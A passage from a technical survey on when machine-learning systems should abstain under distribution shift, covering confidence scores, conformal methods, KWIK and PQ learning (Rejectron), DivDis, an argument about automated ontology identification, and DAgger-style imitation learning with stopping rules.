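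The damage depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. If only 20 had arrived and 12 had passed, the error rate would have been 6.4%. Where the 120 wrong answers fall in the ranking determines whether the designers can repair the system by moving the threshold.

Suppose first that all 120 lie just above the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly removes them, along with perhaps 100 answers to familiar inputs, 15 of which are wrong. The remaining 700 answers include 25 errors, or 3.6%. The score still ranked the inputs well, and only the threshold was wrong. A modest number of labelled examples from deployment would be enough to find a better threshold.

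Now suppose the 120 unfamiliar answers are spread over the same range of confidence as the familiar ones. A threshold that removes half of the familiar answers also removes half of the unfamiliar ones. Even if it removes 30 of the 40 familiar errors, the system still makes 70 errors in 460 answers, or 15.2%. The designers need a different score because this one doesn't rank unfamiliar answers below familiar ones.

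The same distinction explains why better calibrated probabilities may not help. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that many calibration methods make confidences more realistic without changing how they rank the inputs. This makes a fixed threshold such as Chow's 80% more meaningful, but at any coverage the system answers the same inputs and makes the same mistakes. In their tests on small photographs from 100 classes, the most common method, temperature scaling, made the probabilities of three networks more accurate but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved selective performance the most, because it changed the ranking.

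### Measurements under shift

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a question-answering model on a mix of questions like its training data and questions from other sources. Its softmax probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions. With a threshold that kept accuracy at 80% on the questions it answered, the model could answer 48% of the full set. The researchers then trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong, which raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy. The gain must therefore have come from better ranking of the questions by how likely the first model was to be right. The second model was trained on the first one's behaviour on unfamiliar questions, though these could come from different sources than the test questions.

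Rabanser and Papernot measured how far selective classifiers fall short of perfectly ranking the inputs they get right above those they get wrong. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right on 90% of inputs could answer that 90% without a mistake. The gap between actual and perfect performance widened when small photographs were corrupted, and it grew with the severity of the corruption. It also widened for tumour detection when the tissue images came from a hospital that had not contributed to the training data. They conclude that under these shifts, abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

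That conclusion may be too strong, because the gap tends to grow whenever a classifier makes more mistakes, even if the quality of its ranking stays the same. With a random ranking, a classifier that is right 90% of the time falls 10 percentage points short of perfect at low coverage, and one that is right 70% of the time falls 30 points short. So the wider gap shows that abstention left more errors among the answers, but not how much of this came from worse ranking.

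Ranking by confidence can fail, though. Doku studied systems that recommend films and measure their confidence by how many ratings they have collected. This works well when the main problem is missing data, as with a new user. When Doku trained on older ratings and tested on newer ones, raising the threshold reduced accuracy at three points, no fewer than with random abstention. This may be because a long record of old ratings keeps confidence high even after a user's taste has changed. Adding information about how recent the ratings were, or measuring disagreement among several models, reduced the number of such drops to one or two.

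Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, varied the amount of evidence rather than its source. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from 15 to 18 still frames and then from 6, and reported its confidence in each answer.

| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
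| Median confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks the evidence to answer. Average confidence fell by only about 3% when two thirds of the frames were missing. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option, another measure of confidence, rose slightly.

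In this test, the model nonetheless answered fewer questions with the threshold, and its error rate on those it answered stayed near 9%, though this rests on only 18 and 15 mistakes. Accuracy without a threshold fell by less than four percentage points, so many questions evidently did not need the extra frames, and there was no reason for confidence to fall by two thirds. In one of Ortiz's examples, the model wrongly answered a question about how a brown dog holds down a white one, with a reported confidence of 0.70. A threshold of 0.71 would have rejected that answer.

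A harder test removed the first or second half of each video. Ortiz measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option and found that accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% or 78.7%, depending on which half was removed, while average confidence stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. The drops in accuracy are still fairly small, but confidence did not fall with them.

The largest failures come from Lawal and colleagues' regression benchmark, which compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. When the test data resembled the training data, the 95% intervals of the four conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. The researchers then tested conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as concrete older than any in the training set, or a power plant in hotter weather. Average success fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods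 that always gave an answer.

Some of these methods no longer ranked their predictions usefully. Methods built from decision trees predict the same value for every input beyond the range of their training data. Two of them, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, compared with a true average of 25.4. Their intervals did not widen and contained the true value at most 4% of the time. The simplest conformal method gives every prediction an interval of the same width, so the width cannot identify the worst predictions.

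By contrast, the intervals from the ensemble of neural networks contained the true value only 60% of the time, but they tended to be wider where the ensemble's errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across datasets. The intervals were too narrow, but because their widths roughly tracked the errors, multiplying them by a suitable factor could fix much of the problem. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether familiar data alone is enough to find that factor. Their other results are discouraging, since improvements from tuning on familiar data did not predict improvements under the severe shifts.

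Only one of the 12 methods could abstain. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input, and abstains when those examples cannot support a finite interval. Under the severe shifts, it abstained on 85% of inputs on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new conditions lay entirely outside the training range. Abstaining is arguably the right response there, since the calibration data contain almost no information about such conditions. However, for concrete it answered only about 3% of inputs, and a third of those intervals still missed the true value.

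The method also abstained when it had too little calibration data. On a small dataset about yachts, it abstained on 31% of inputs even though they came from the same distribution as the training data. When this method abstains, therefore, the input is not always unfamiliar.

### Scores designed to hold up

Liang and colleagues propose basing the score on margins between the raw class scores instead of on softmax probabilities. The simplest margin is the highest class score minus the second highest, so class scores of 10, 4 and 2 give a margin of 6.

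One advantage of margins is that they keep their order when every class score is multiplied by the same positive factor. Softmax probabilities can change order, so a ranking based on them depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Suppose the top class for one input scores 2 points above its only serious rival, while the top class for another scores 3 points above each of ten rivals. Softmax gives the first input a confidence of 88% and the second 67%. Tripling all the class scores would leave the network's labels unchanged, but the second input would now rank slightly higher, at 99.9% against 99.8%.

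Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the question of which score would be best in principle. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and p_w(x) its density among those it labels wrongly. The best score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that no other rule that rejects the same share of correct answers accepts fewer wrong ones.

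The ratio has a simple connection to Chow's rule. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = s(x) × P(right) / P(wrong)

so ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by their chance of being right. The equation also shows how a threshold can go wrong while the ranking survives. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule requires odds of at least 4 to 1. If the classifier is right on 90% of all inputs, the overall odds are 9 to 1, and an input needs a ratio of at least 4/9, or 0.44. If a shift lowers overall accuracy to 60% but leaves the ratios unchanged, the overall odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the required ratio rises to 2.67.

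The two densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate them from the training set. They divide the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. One of their scores compares a new input's Mahalanobis distance to the two groups, and another compares its distance to the nearest neighbours in each. The Mahalanobis score is optimal if the features in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the nearest-neighbour score is optimal in the limit of infinite data. Either score can be combined with the margin.

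The table shows results for EVA, a large image classifier. Each shifted test mixes the unusual images with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Lower numbers are better. The last three columns use the rescaled area, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one.

| Test images | Area, softmax | Rescaled, softmax | Rescaled, margin | Rescaled, Mahalanobis comparison with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
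| ImageNet only | 0.033 | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| With newly collected photographs | 0.039 | 0.266 | 0.168 | 0.158 |
| With sketches | 0.082 | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.172 |
| With corrupted images | 0.064 | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.143 |

Switching from softmax to the margin produced most of the improvement. Adding the Mahalanobis comparison helped a little more in every test. On product reviews, with a different model, the gains were much smaller. The rescaled area under shift was 0.401 for softmax, 0.410 for the margin and 0.387 for the best combination.

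These figures also help to interpret Rabanser and Papernot's widening gap. Adding corrupted images nearly doubled the ordinary area for softmax but reduced the rescaled area, so the system made more mistakes but its ranking did not get worse. Adding sketches increased both areas, so in that test the ranking did get worse. The mixed tests are somewhat easy, however, because a score can do well just by placing corrupted images below clean ones.

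The theory defines the two densities over whatever inputs the classifier meets, including shifted ones, but the method's estimates use only mistakes from the training set. A new kind of mistake may look nothing like those. If an unknown class has the same features as correctly labelled training examples, its estimated likelihood ratio will be high and the system will answer.

A different approach leaves the confidence score unchanged and adjusts the threshold during use. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) designed a method for systems whose users mark each answer as right or wrong. For each question, the system picks a threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring those that have worked well so far. If it answers with a confidence of 0.7, the user's verdict applies to every threshold up to 0.7, since the system would have given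 the same answer with any of them. This makes the method learn much faster.

With a target error rate of α, the excess errors after T questions are

errors − α × answers

Lee and colleagues prove that, on average, this excess grows no faster than √T, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing how the system handled the previous ones. If the bound were exactly √T, the excess could reach 100 after 10,000 questions (1%) and 1,000 after a million (0.1%). The guarantee holds even if future questions don't resemble past ones, because the feedback shows when the threshold is too loose.

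This protection arrives only after mistakes have happened, and it depends on users who can recognise a wrong answer. When the system abstains, it gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right. The method also cannot fix a bad ranking. Its list of thresholds includes one so high that the system never answers. If unfamiliar questions receive the same confidence as familiar ones, the system may be able to meet its target only by abstaining on nearly everything.

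## Abstaining when rules that fit the examples disagree

A confidence score comes from the one rule that training happened to produce. If that rule is wrong, as "go right" was in CoinRun, the score may still be high. A system can instead keep every rule it can represent that fits the examples seen so far, a set called the version space, and answer only when all those rules agree.

Suppose the system is considering three rules from the number puzzle: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. It accepts 7 because all three rules accept it, and rejects 8 because all three reject it. It abstains on 9 and 21 because the rules disagree about them. Neither 7 nor 8 was among the examples, so the system has classified new numbers without guessing which rule is right.

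If the right rule is on the list, the system cannot make a mistake. No correct example ever eliminates the right rule, so a unanimous answer is always the right rule's answer too. But the system's behaviour depends heavily on what else is on the list:

| Rules on the list | 7 | 8 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three rules above | accept | reject | abstain | abstain | reject |
| The three, plus "only these four" | abstain | reject | abstain | abstain | reject |
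| The three, plus "all primes" | accept | reject | abstain | abstain | abstain |

Adding one implausible rule, "only these four", makes the system abstain on 7, because that rule rejects 7 while the others accept it. A learner that can represent every possible rule would abstain on every new input, because for each rule that accepts the input there is another that differs only in rejecting it.

Leaving the intended rule off the list is more dangerous than including a silly one. If the person meant "all primes" and the list has only the original three rules, the system rejects 2 with full confidence. Designers can reduce this risk by adding more rules, but the system will then abstain more often.

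### Learning without mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this idea into a framework called KWIK. An adversary may choose each input, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it then sees the correct label. With high probability, the learner must give no wrong answers in the entire run, and it may abstain only a limited number of times.

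The version-space rule abstains at most |H| − 1 times if H is a finite class of deterministic rules and the labels contain no errors. Whenever the system abstains, at least two of the remaining rules disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. With three rules, the system abstains at most twice. If it abstains on 9 and learns that 9 doesn't belong, only "primes from 3 to 19" is left and it never abstains again. If 9 does belong, two rules remain, and a label for 21 would eliminate one of them.

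The limit on abstentions can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten customers, there are 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, although 1,024 groups could turn up.

KWIK learning also works for some infinite classes of rules. Suppose an agent wants the cheapest route through a network, and the cost of each step is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. After one trip, an ordinary learner might pick weights that fit the costs it has seen, wrongly conclude that the other routes are more expensive, and take the same route forever. A KWIK learner works out which other costs follow from the ones it has seen. If steps with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) cost 3 and 1, then a step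 with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are. The cost of (0, 0, 1) is still unknown, so the agent has a reason to try a route that includes it. It needs to discover at most d such costs.

Other simple classes can require very many abstentions to learn without mistakes. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the example of a class of rules that each make exactly one input positive. If each input is 20 binary digits, there are about a million possible rules, and the learner may have to abstain about a million times. If it were allowed one mistake, it could answer "no" until it was wrong, and never abstain.

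Sayedi and colleagues show how to make this trade for any finite class. While the version space is large, the system follows the majority if fewer than √|H| rules disagree with it, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention then eliminates at least √|H| rules. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| rules, and from then on the system answers only when all the remaining rules agree. With a slightly better threshold, allowing one mistake reduces the maximum number of abstentions from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|). For a million rules, the maximum is about 1,400 with one mistake allowed and about 300 with two.

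*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a post about AI safety, points out that a limit on the number of mistakes does not prevent one from happening at a pivotal decision. The post also considers learners that choose their own questions. If each question could split the remaining rules evenly, about 20 questions would be enough to find the right rule among a million. But the list may contain a main rule and many copies of it, each with a single exception in a different place. If the main rule is right, each question eliminates at most one copy. A class of computer programs would probably contain many such copies.

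Noise makes the learner abstain more, because one label is no longer enough to eliminate a rule. The KWIK learner abstains up to 185 times on the same question before it can estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

None of this helps if the right rule isn't among the system's candidates. Suppose again that the person meant "all primes" and the system starts with the original three rules. It abstains on 9, learns that 9 doesn't belong, and is left with "primes from 3 to 19". It will now wrongly reject 2, 23 and 29, and it will never discover these errors because a KWIK learner sees labels only when it abstains.

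### Inductive ambiguity identification

Taylor and colleagues study this problem for advanced AI, calling it inductive ambiguity identification. They want a system that detects when its training data leave a classification badly underdetermined, and queries the user only when necessary. The tank classifier should detect that its training data include no Soviet tanks under cloud, and query the user about how to handle one. They deliberately set an extreme standard, which is that the system should make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

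KWIK comes closer to this standard than the other methods discussed. Conformal prediction allows a fixed rate of errors, but even one error could be highly undesirable. A Bayesian classifier could become uncertain about the cloudy Soviet tank if it had a variable for how much light levels matter, but someone has to make sure it has the right variables. A KWIK learner with one rule for tank type and another for brightness would abstain on a sunny picture of an American tank. Its guarantee also holds when inputs depend on the system's own behaviour, because it doesn't require new inputs to resemble the training data. For example, it would still hold if the Soviets learned about the classifier and began disguising their tanks.

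Taylor and colleagues nonetheless consider KWIK far from sufficient. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules or linear rules with few features. The guarantees also rely on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among those the learner can represent. An "agnostic" version of KWIK relaxes this assumption somewhat, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an ideal learner would detect patterns that none of its rules can explain and flag its predictions accordingly. In the number puzzle, the learner would have to treat its list of rules as possibly incomplete before seeing any number that contradicted the list.

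### Zero errors from a fixed training set

A deployed classifier often can't ask for labels. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this case in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). The system learns from labelled examples and must then never answer a new input wrongly. The rules that fit all the examples form the version space. If two of them disagree about an input, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong. A system that answers only when all the rules in the version space agree therefore has the highest coverage of any system that guarantees zero error.

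For a finite class, and new inputs from the same distribution as the examples, a short argument shows that coverage can be high. The remaining rules all agree on the training examples, so none of these examples falls in the region where the system abstains. If that region had probability greater than ε, all m examples would miss it with probability at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|H| possible version spaces, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the system abstains on no more than

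(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new inputs. With 100 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, that is about 0.7%.

Larger classes of rules can require far more examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 proof by Jyrki Kivinen that making no errors while rarely abstaining requires exponentially many examples, even when the rules are simple rectangles and the inputs are uniformly distributed.

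The zero-error guarantee holds however the inputs change, as long as the true rule stays the same and is in the class of rules being considered. The coverage guarantee can fail, because the system may abstain on all the new inputs if they come from a different distribution than the examples.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues relax the demand for zero errors and give the learner one more source of information. In PQ learning, P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the inputs in use, which may be completely different. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer, and two quantities must both be small:

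- the probability that it abstains on an input from P
- the probability that it answers an input from Q wrongly

Abstention on Q has no limit, because abstaining on all unfamiliar inputs may be the right response. Abstention on P must still be limited, or the system could abstain on everything.

Examining the unlabelled inputs together can reveal problems that no single input would. If an adversary finds one image that the classifier gets wrong and submits thousands of near-copies, each copy may look normal, but a dense cluster of inputs where the training set had almost none is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in 2020, COVID lung scans could have formed such a cluster for a system trained on earlier scans.

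Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that would expose such a problem:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Find another rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the unlabelled inputs as possible, counting only those that the system would still answer.
3. If c disagrees on no more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, stop.
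4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Suppose h is "all odd numbers" and the unlabelled inputs are 7, 8, 9, 15, 21 and 25. The rule "primes from 3 to 19" disagrees with h on the last four, so the system abstains on them. The rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19" agrees with h about 7 and 8, so the search ends, having needed only one rival to settle all six inputs.

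An ordinary training procedure can find the rival that step 2 requires, which is a rule with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains each training example n + 1 times with h's label, and each unlabelled input still under consideration once with the opposite of h's label. Each round removes more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, so with ε = 5% there can be at most 20 rounds.

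This works because the true rule is itself a possible rival, since it agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs that the system still answers, the true rule would disagree with h there, and the search could not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it is unlikely to abstain often on new inputs from P.

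Let d be the VC dimension of the class. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from P and wrongly answers at most 2ε* of inputs from Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With d = 10, δ = 1% and a million inputs of each kind, ε* is about 3.4%. The system would abstain on at most 3.4% of familiar inputs and wrongly answer at most 6.8% of inputs in use. These worst-case guarantees hold for any Q, but they are weak for a million labelled examples. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much for ordinary learning without a shift. This square-root rate is unavoidable for some classes.

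As with conformal risk control, the limit on wrong answers is a share of all inputs the system receives during deployment, including those it abstains on, so selective risk can be much higher than the limit if the system abstains often.

PQ learning assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same, so it covers covariate shift but not a change in the goal. The basic guarantee also assumes realizability, though a variant requires only that some rule in the class has an error of at most η on both P and Q. Under this weaker assumption, no method can guarantee that the rates of wrong answers on Q and abstentions on P are both below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this limit is 5%.

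### When abstention is unavoidable

Two rules can agree on every input from P and give opposite answers to an input that occurs only in Q. Both rules produce the same training data, so more examples from P cannot show which rule is correct. If both are possible, any answer the system gives to that input is wrong under one of them. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert over many steps, and makes the same argument about the expert's actions in situations that never occur in training.

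A system doesn't always have to abstain on inputs its examples don't cover. In the number puzzle, all three rules reject 8, although 8 was not an example. A system can answer an unfamiliar input when every rule in its class that fits the examples gives the same answer, but that answer is only as reliable as the assumption that the class contains the right rule.

Where P and Q overlap, the limit on abstention carries over from P to Q. For example, some inputs may be at most five times as common in Q as in P. If the system abstains on 1% of inputs from P, then the inputs of this kind that it abstains on make up at most 5% of Q. This limit doesn't apply to inputs that never occur in P.

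Abstaining when rules disagree can disproportionately affect people missing from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that classified gender from photographs much less accurately for dark-skinned faces, probably because they had learned mostly from light-skinned ones. They say PQ learning should not be used here because it could reject some groups far more often than others. It would be better to collect more representative data or not use machine learning at all.

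### The cost of finding a rival

Rejectron assumes that the learner can find the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes of rules. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this difficulty is inherent to PQ learning and not just to Rejectron. When P can be any distribution, PQ learning for rules of the form "all of these features are present" is as hard as a long-standing problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

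A system could instead accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs at once, but this is not fundamentally easier than deciding input by input when P can be any distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, in this setting, any efficient batch method that guarantees accuracy whenever it accepts can be converted into an efficient method for deciding input by input.

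If the method rejects a batch, it has detected a difference, perhaps a faint one, between the training inputs and the new ones. The conversion uses many such differences to divide the possible inputs into regions. In some regions, the method accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain almost only new inputs, and the system abstains there. The rest contain so few of the new inputs that mistakes there hardly matter. The equivalence also means that the hardness results apply to the batch decision, even for rules with a single flat boundary.

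One of the two known ways around this is to assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ algorithms under such an assumption for basic classes such as rules with a flat boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the approach to rules that combine a fixed number of flat boundaries, for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. The new inputs can still be anything, but training inputs such as photographs are unlikely to satisfy the assumption.

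The other option is to let the learner ask for labels. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner that can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the new inputs can efficiently PQ-learn rules with a flat boundary, whatever the two distributions are. It uses the labels to estimate the boundary accurately, then answers only for inputs far enough from that estimate that the remaining error can't change the answer.

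### Training networks to disagree

Neural networks can represent far too many rules to list, so a practical system has to keep a small selection. Training several networks in the same way may not produce a useful selection. The CoinRun agents trained from different random starting points consistently learned to move to the right, so they would have voted unanimously for the wrong rule.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, introduces DivDis, a method that trains a network with several output layers, or heads, to learn different rules. Every head must fit the labelled examples, but on unlabelled inputs from the new source, a penalty discourages the heads from making predictions that depend on each other. If the unlabelled inputs include sunny American tanks and cloudy Soviet ones, one head may learn to use brightness and another the shape of the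 tank. DivDis then uses a few additional labels to choose the best head. A system without those labels could abstain wherever the heads disagree.

The heads serve much the same purpose as Rejectron's rivals, but without a comparable guarantee. Rejectron continues until no rule in its class disagrees with the classifier on many of the unlabelled inputs. A fixed number of heads, however, can all miss the right rule and agree on a wrong answer. The penalty also rewards disagreement whether or not the resulting rule is sensible, so a head could learn the equivalent of "only these four" and make the system abstain on ordinary inputs.

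Goldwasser and colleagues tested an even simpler approximation on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters, and a second model to distinguish those images from the unlabelled test images. The system abstained when the second model confidently identified an image as a test image. In one test, half the images were capitals. In the other, half were near-copies of a few images that the classifier got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable confidence threshold, the system rarely abstained on ordinary lowercase letters and made few mistakes on the images it answered.

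By comparison, SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing any test images, had an error rate of 0.8% on the test with capitals, where it rejected mostly capitals, but 77% on the test with near-copies. This supports using unlabelled inputs to guard against repeated mistakes. However, the adversary's images were easy to recognise as a group, and the system that uses unlabelled inputs needs a large batch of them before it can decide which to answer. Where answers can't wait, developers could still run that system afterwards to find cases that need review.

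An input can also be new without plausible rules disagreeing about it. If every photograph in use came from a new camera, the second model might identify all of them as new, and the system would abstain even if all the rules that fitted the examples agreed on how to label each one. Rejectron would answer in that case.

### Would a safe extension prove too much?

All these guarantees depend on a class of rules that someone chose in advance. A system that could safely extend any concept from a few clear examples would be better. The LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that this is probably impossible, because such a system would have implausibly strong consequences.

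The post imagines an AI that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. A second program, the reporter, reads the AI's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can label only a set of easy cases. "Automated ontology identification" means finding a suitable reporter from those labels, and the post requires two things of it:

- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". It may answer "no" when the truth is "yes", so "no" works like abstention.
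- Generalisation: the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Once the new case joins the easy set, running the method again must produce another case, which also joins the set. If this can always continue, it can end only with a reporter that answers every case correctly, including cases so strange that people would have to rethink what they meant by the question. How they would rethink it depends on their values. But the labels covered only plain factual questions, so the post asks where the information about those values could have come from.

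One plan for robotic surgery on a pet dog would leave the dog's whole body mirror-imaged, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. Mirror-imaging would not harm the diamond, and moving or rotating would harm neither the diamond nor the dog. A system that generalizes "healthy" from ordinary dogs must therefore treat mirror-imaging differently from rotation. According to the post, it could do so only if it knew what people value in a dog.

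The version-space rule can satisfy both of this argument's requirements once. If one of the three original rules is right, the system safely accepts 7. Every remaining rule already accepts 7, so adding it to the examples eliminates none of them, and the second round finds no new cases. A method can therefore extend a concept safely and still stop. The argument fails because it assumes that each larger easy set allows at least one further extension.

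Several commenters objected to the same step, arguing that repeating a method on its own answers cannot create information. According to the post, each round could use new sensors and a new predictive model, which might provide more information. But that information would be about the world, and not necessarily about what the person meant. For example, learning more about which numbers are prime does not reveal whether someone had primes in mind.

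A classifier might keep improving forever without getting very far. One commenter imagined an essay classifier that learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text in each round, so it keeps handling new cases but never learns anything about the essays' subjects. Mistakes would also accumulate if each round were only approximately safe. If each round had an independent 0.1% chance of adding a wrong case, the chance of at least one wrong case after 1,000 rounds would be 63%.

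The post acknowledges that it has no formal proof of impossibility. Its argument counts against a method that guarantees further progress from every easy set, but not against one that sometimes stops. The post addresses this possibility, arguing that knowing when to stop also requires understanding people's values.

That reply is partly right. A system can abstain on the mirror-imaged dog if its list of rules includes both "healthy means having normal organs" and "healthy means being able to live", since both fit every ordinary dog but disagree about this one. It doesn't need to know which rule is right, so abstaining takes less knowledge than answering. But someone still has to make sure that the list includes "able to live" and leaves out rules such as "healthy unless rotated". That rule would fit the examples equally well if no dog in them had been rotated, and it would make the system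 abstain on harmless cases.

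## Learning from demonstrations and knowing when to stop

Unlike an image classifier, an agent affects what it sees next through its actions. One wrong action can therefore put it in a situation different from any in its training, even if nothing else about the world has changed.

### How mistakes compound

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. If the recordings come from a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane, they contain almost no views from the edge of the road. A cloned policy that drifts towards the edge then has few examples of how to steer back, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift farther.

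Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in a situation from the expert's own runs. Let T be the number of steps and J the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

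The extra cost can grow with T² because the clone has T chances to make its first mistake and, in the worst case, that mistake makes every remaining step go wrong. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the extra cost can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no lasting effect.

Some tasks do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task in which each prediction uses the previous one as input. With the same 100 steps and 0.1% error rate, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. But Goel and colleagues cite recent theory showing that in some settings the guarantee for cloning does not get worse with length.

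### Labels for the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the right action.
4. Add the labels to the dataset, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

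After N rounds, the developers keep whichever policy does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

If N is roughly proportional to uT and each round supplies unlimited data, one of the policies satisfies

J(DAgger) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 3, 100 steps and an ε_N of 0.1%, the middle term is 0.3, compared with 10 for cloning.

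The bound grows linearly with T only if u stays small. That assumption is reasonable for a car that an expert can steer back to the middle of the lane within a few seconds. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The error ε_N may also be larger than ε, because the policy has to act correctly in a wider range of situations.

Labelling every situation takes a lot of the expert's time, so later versions of DAgger involve the expert only in selected situations. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. In robot-gated versions, the robot requests help. EnsembleDAgger does this when several trained policies disagree, and ThriftyDAgger when a situation seems new or risky. Diff-DAgger, designed for policies that generate actions by gradually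 removing noise, requests help when the policy's training loss is high. LazyDAgger also regulates when the expert takes over and for how long. These methods use abstention to decide which examples to collect, so the expert has to be available during training.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

Goel and colleagues study an agent that cannot ask for labels and has to work in an environment that responds differently to its actions. For example, a car may learn on dry roads and then have to drive on ice. Their method, SeqRejectron, adapts Rejectron to sequences of actions. It receives two kinds of recording:

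- demonstrations from the training environment, which show both the situations and the expert's actions
- recordings of the same expert in the new environment, which show only the situations

Dashcam footage is an example of the second kind, since it shows where a driver went but not the steering commands. The method returns a policy π and a rule for when to stop, and these must meet two requirements. Completeness means that the policy rarely stops in the training environment:

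P(π stops before the end) ≤ ε

Soundness means that, in the new environment, the policy costs little more than the expert up to the point where it stops:

J(π until it stops) − J(expert until the same rule stops) ≤ ε

A policy that stops immediately is always sound, and one that never stops is always complete, so the difficulty lies in achieving both.

When the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, the method works as follows:

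1. Find the version space, here every policy in the chosen class that fits the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy in the version space as the base policy.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of other policies from the version space, called validators.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first situation where any validator would act differently.

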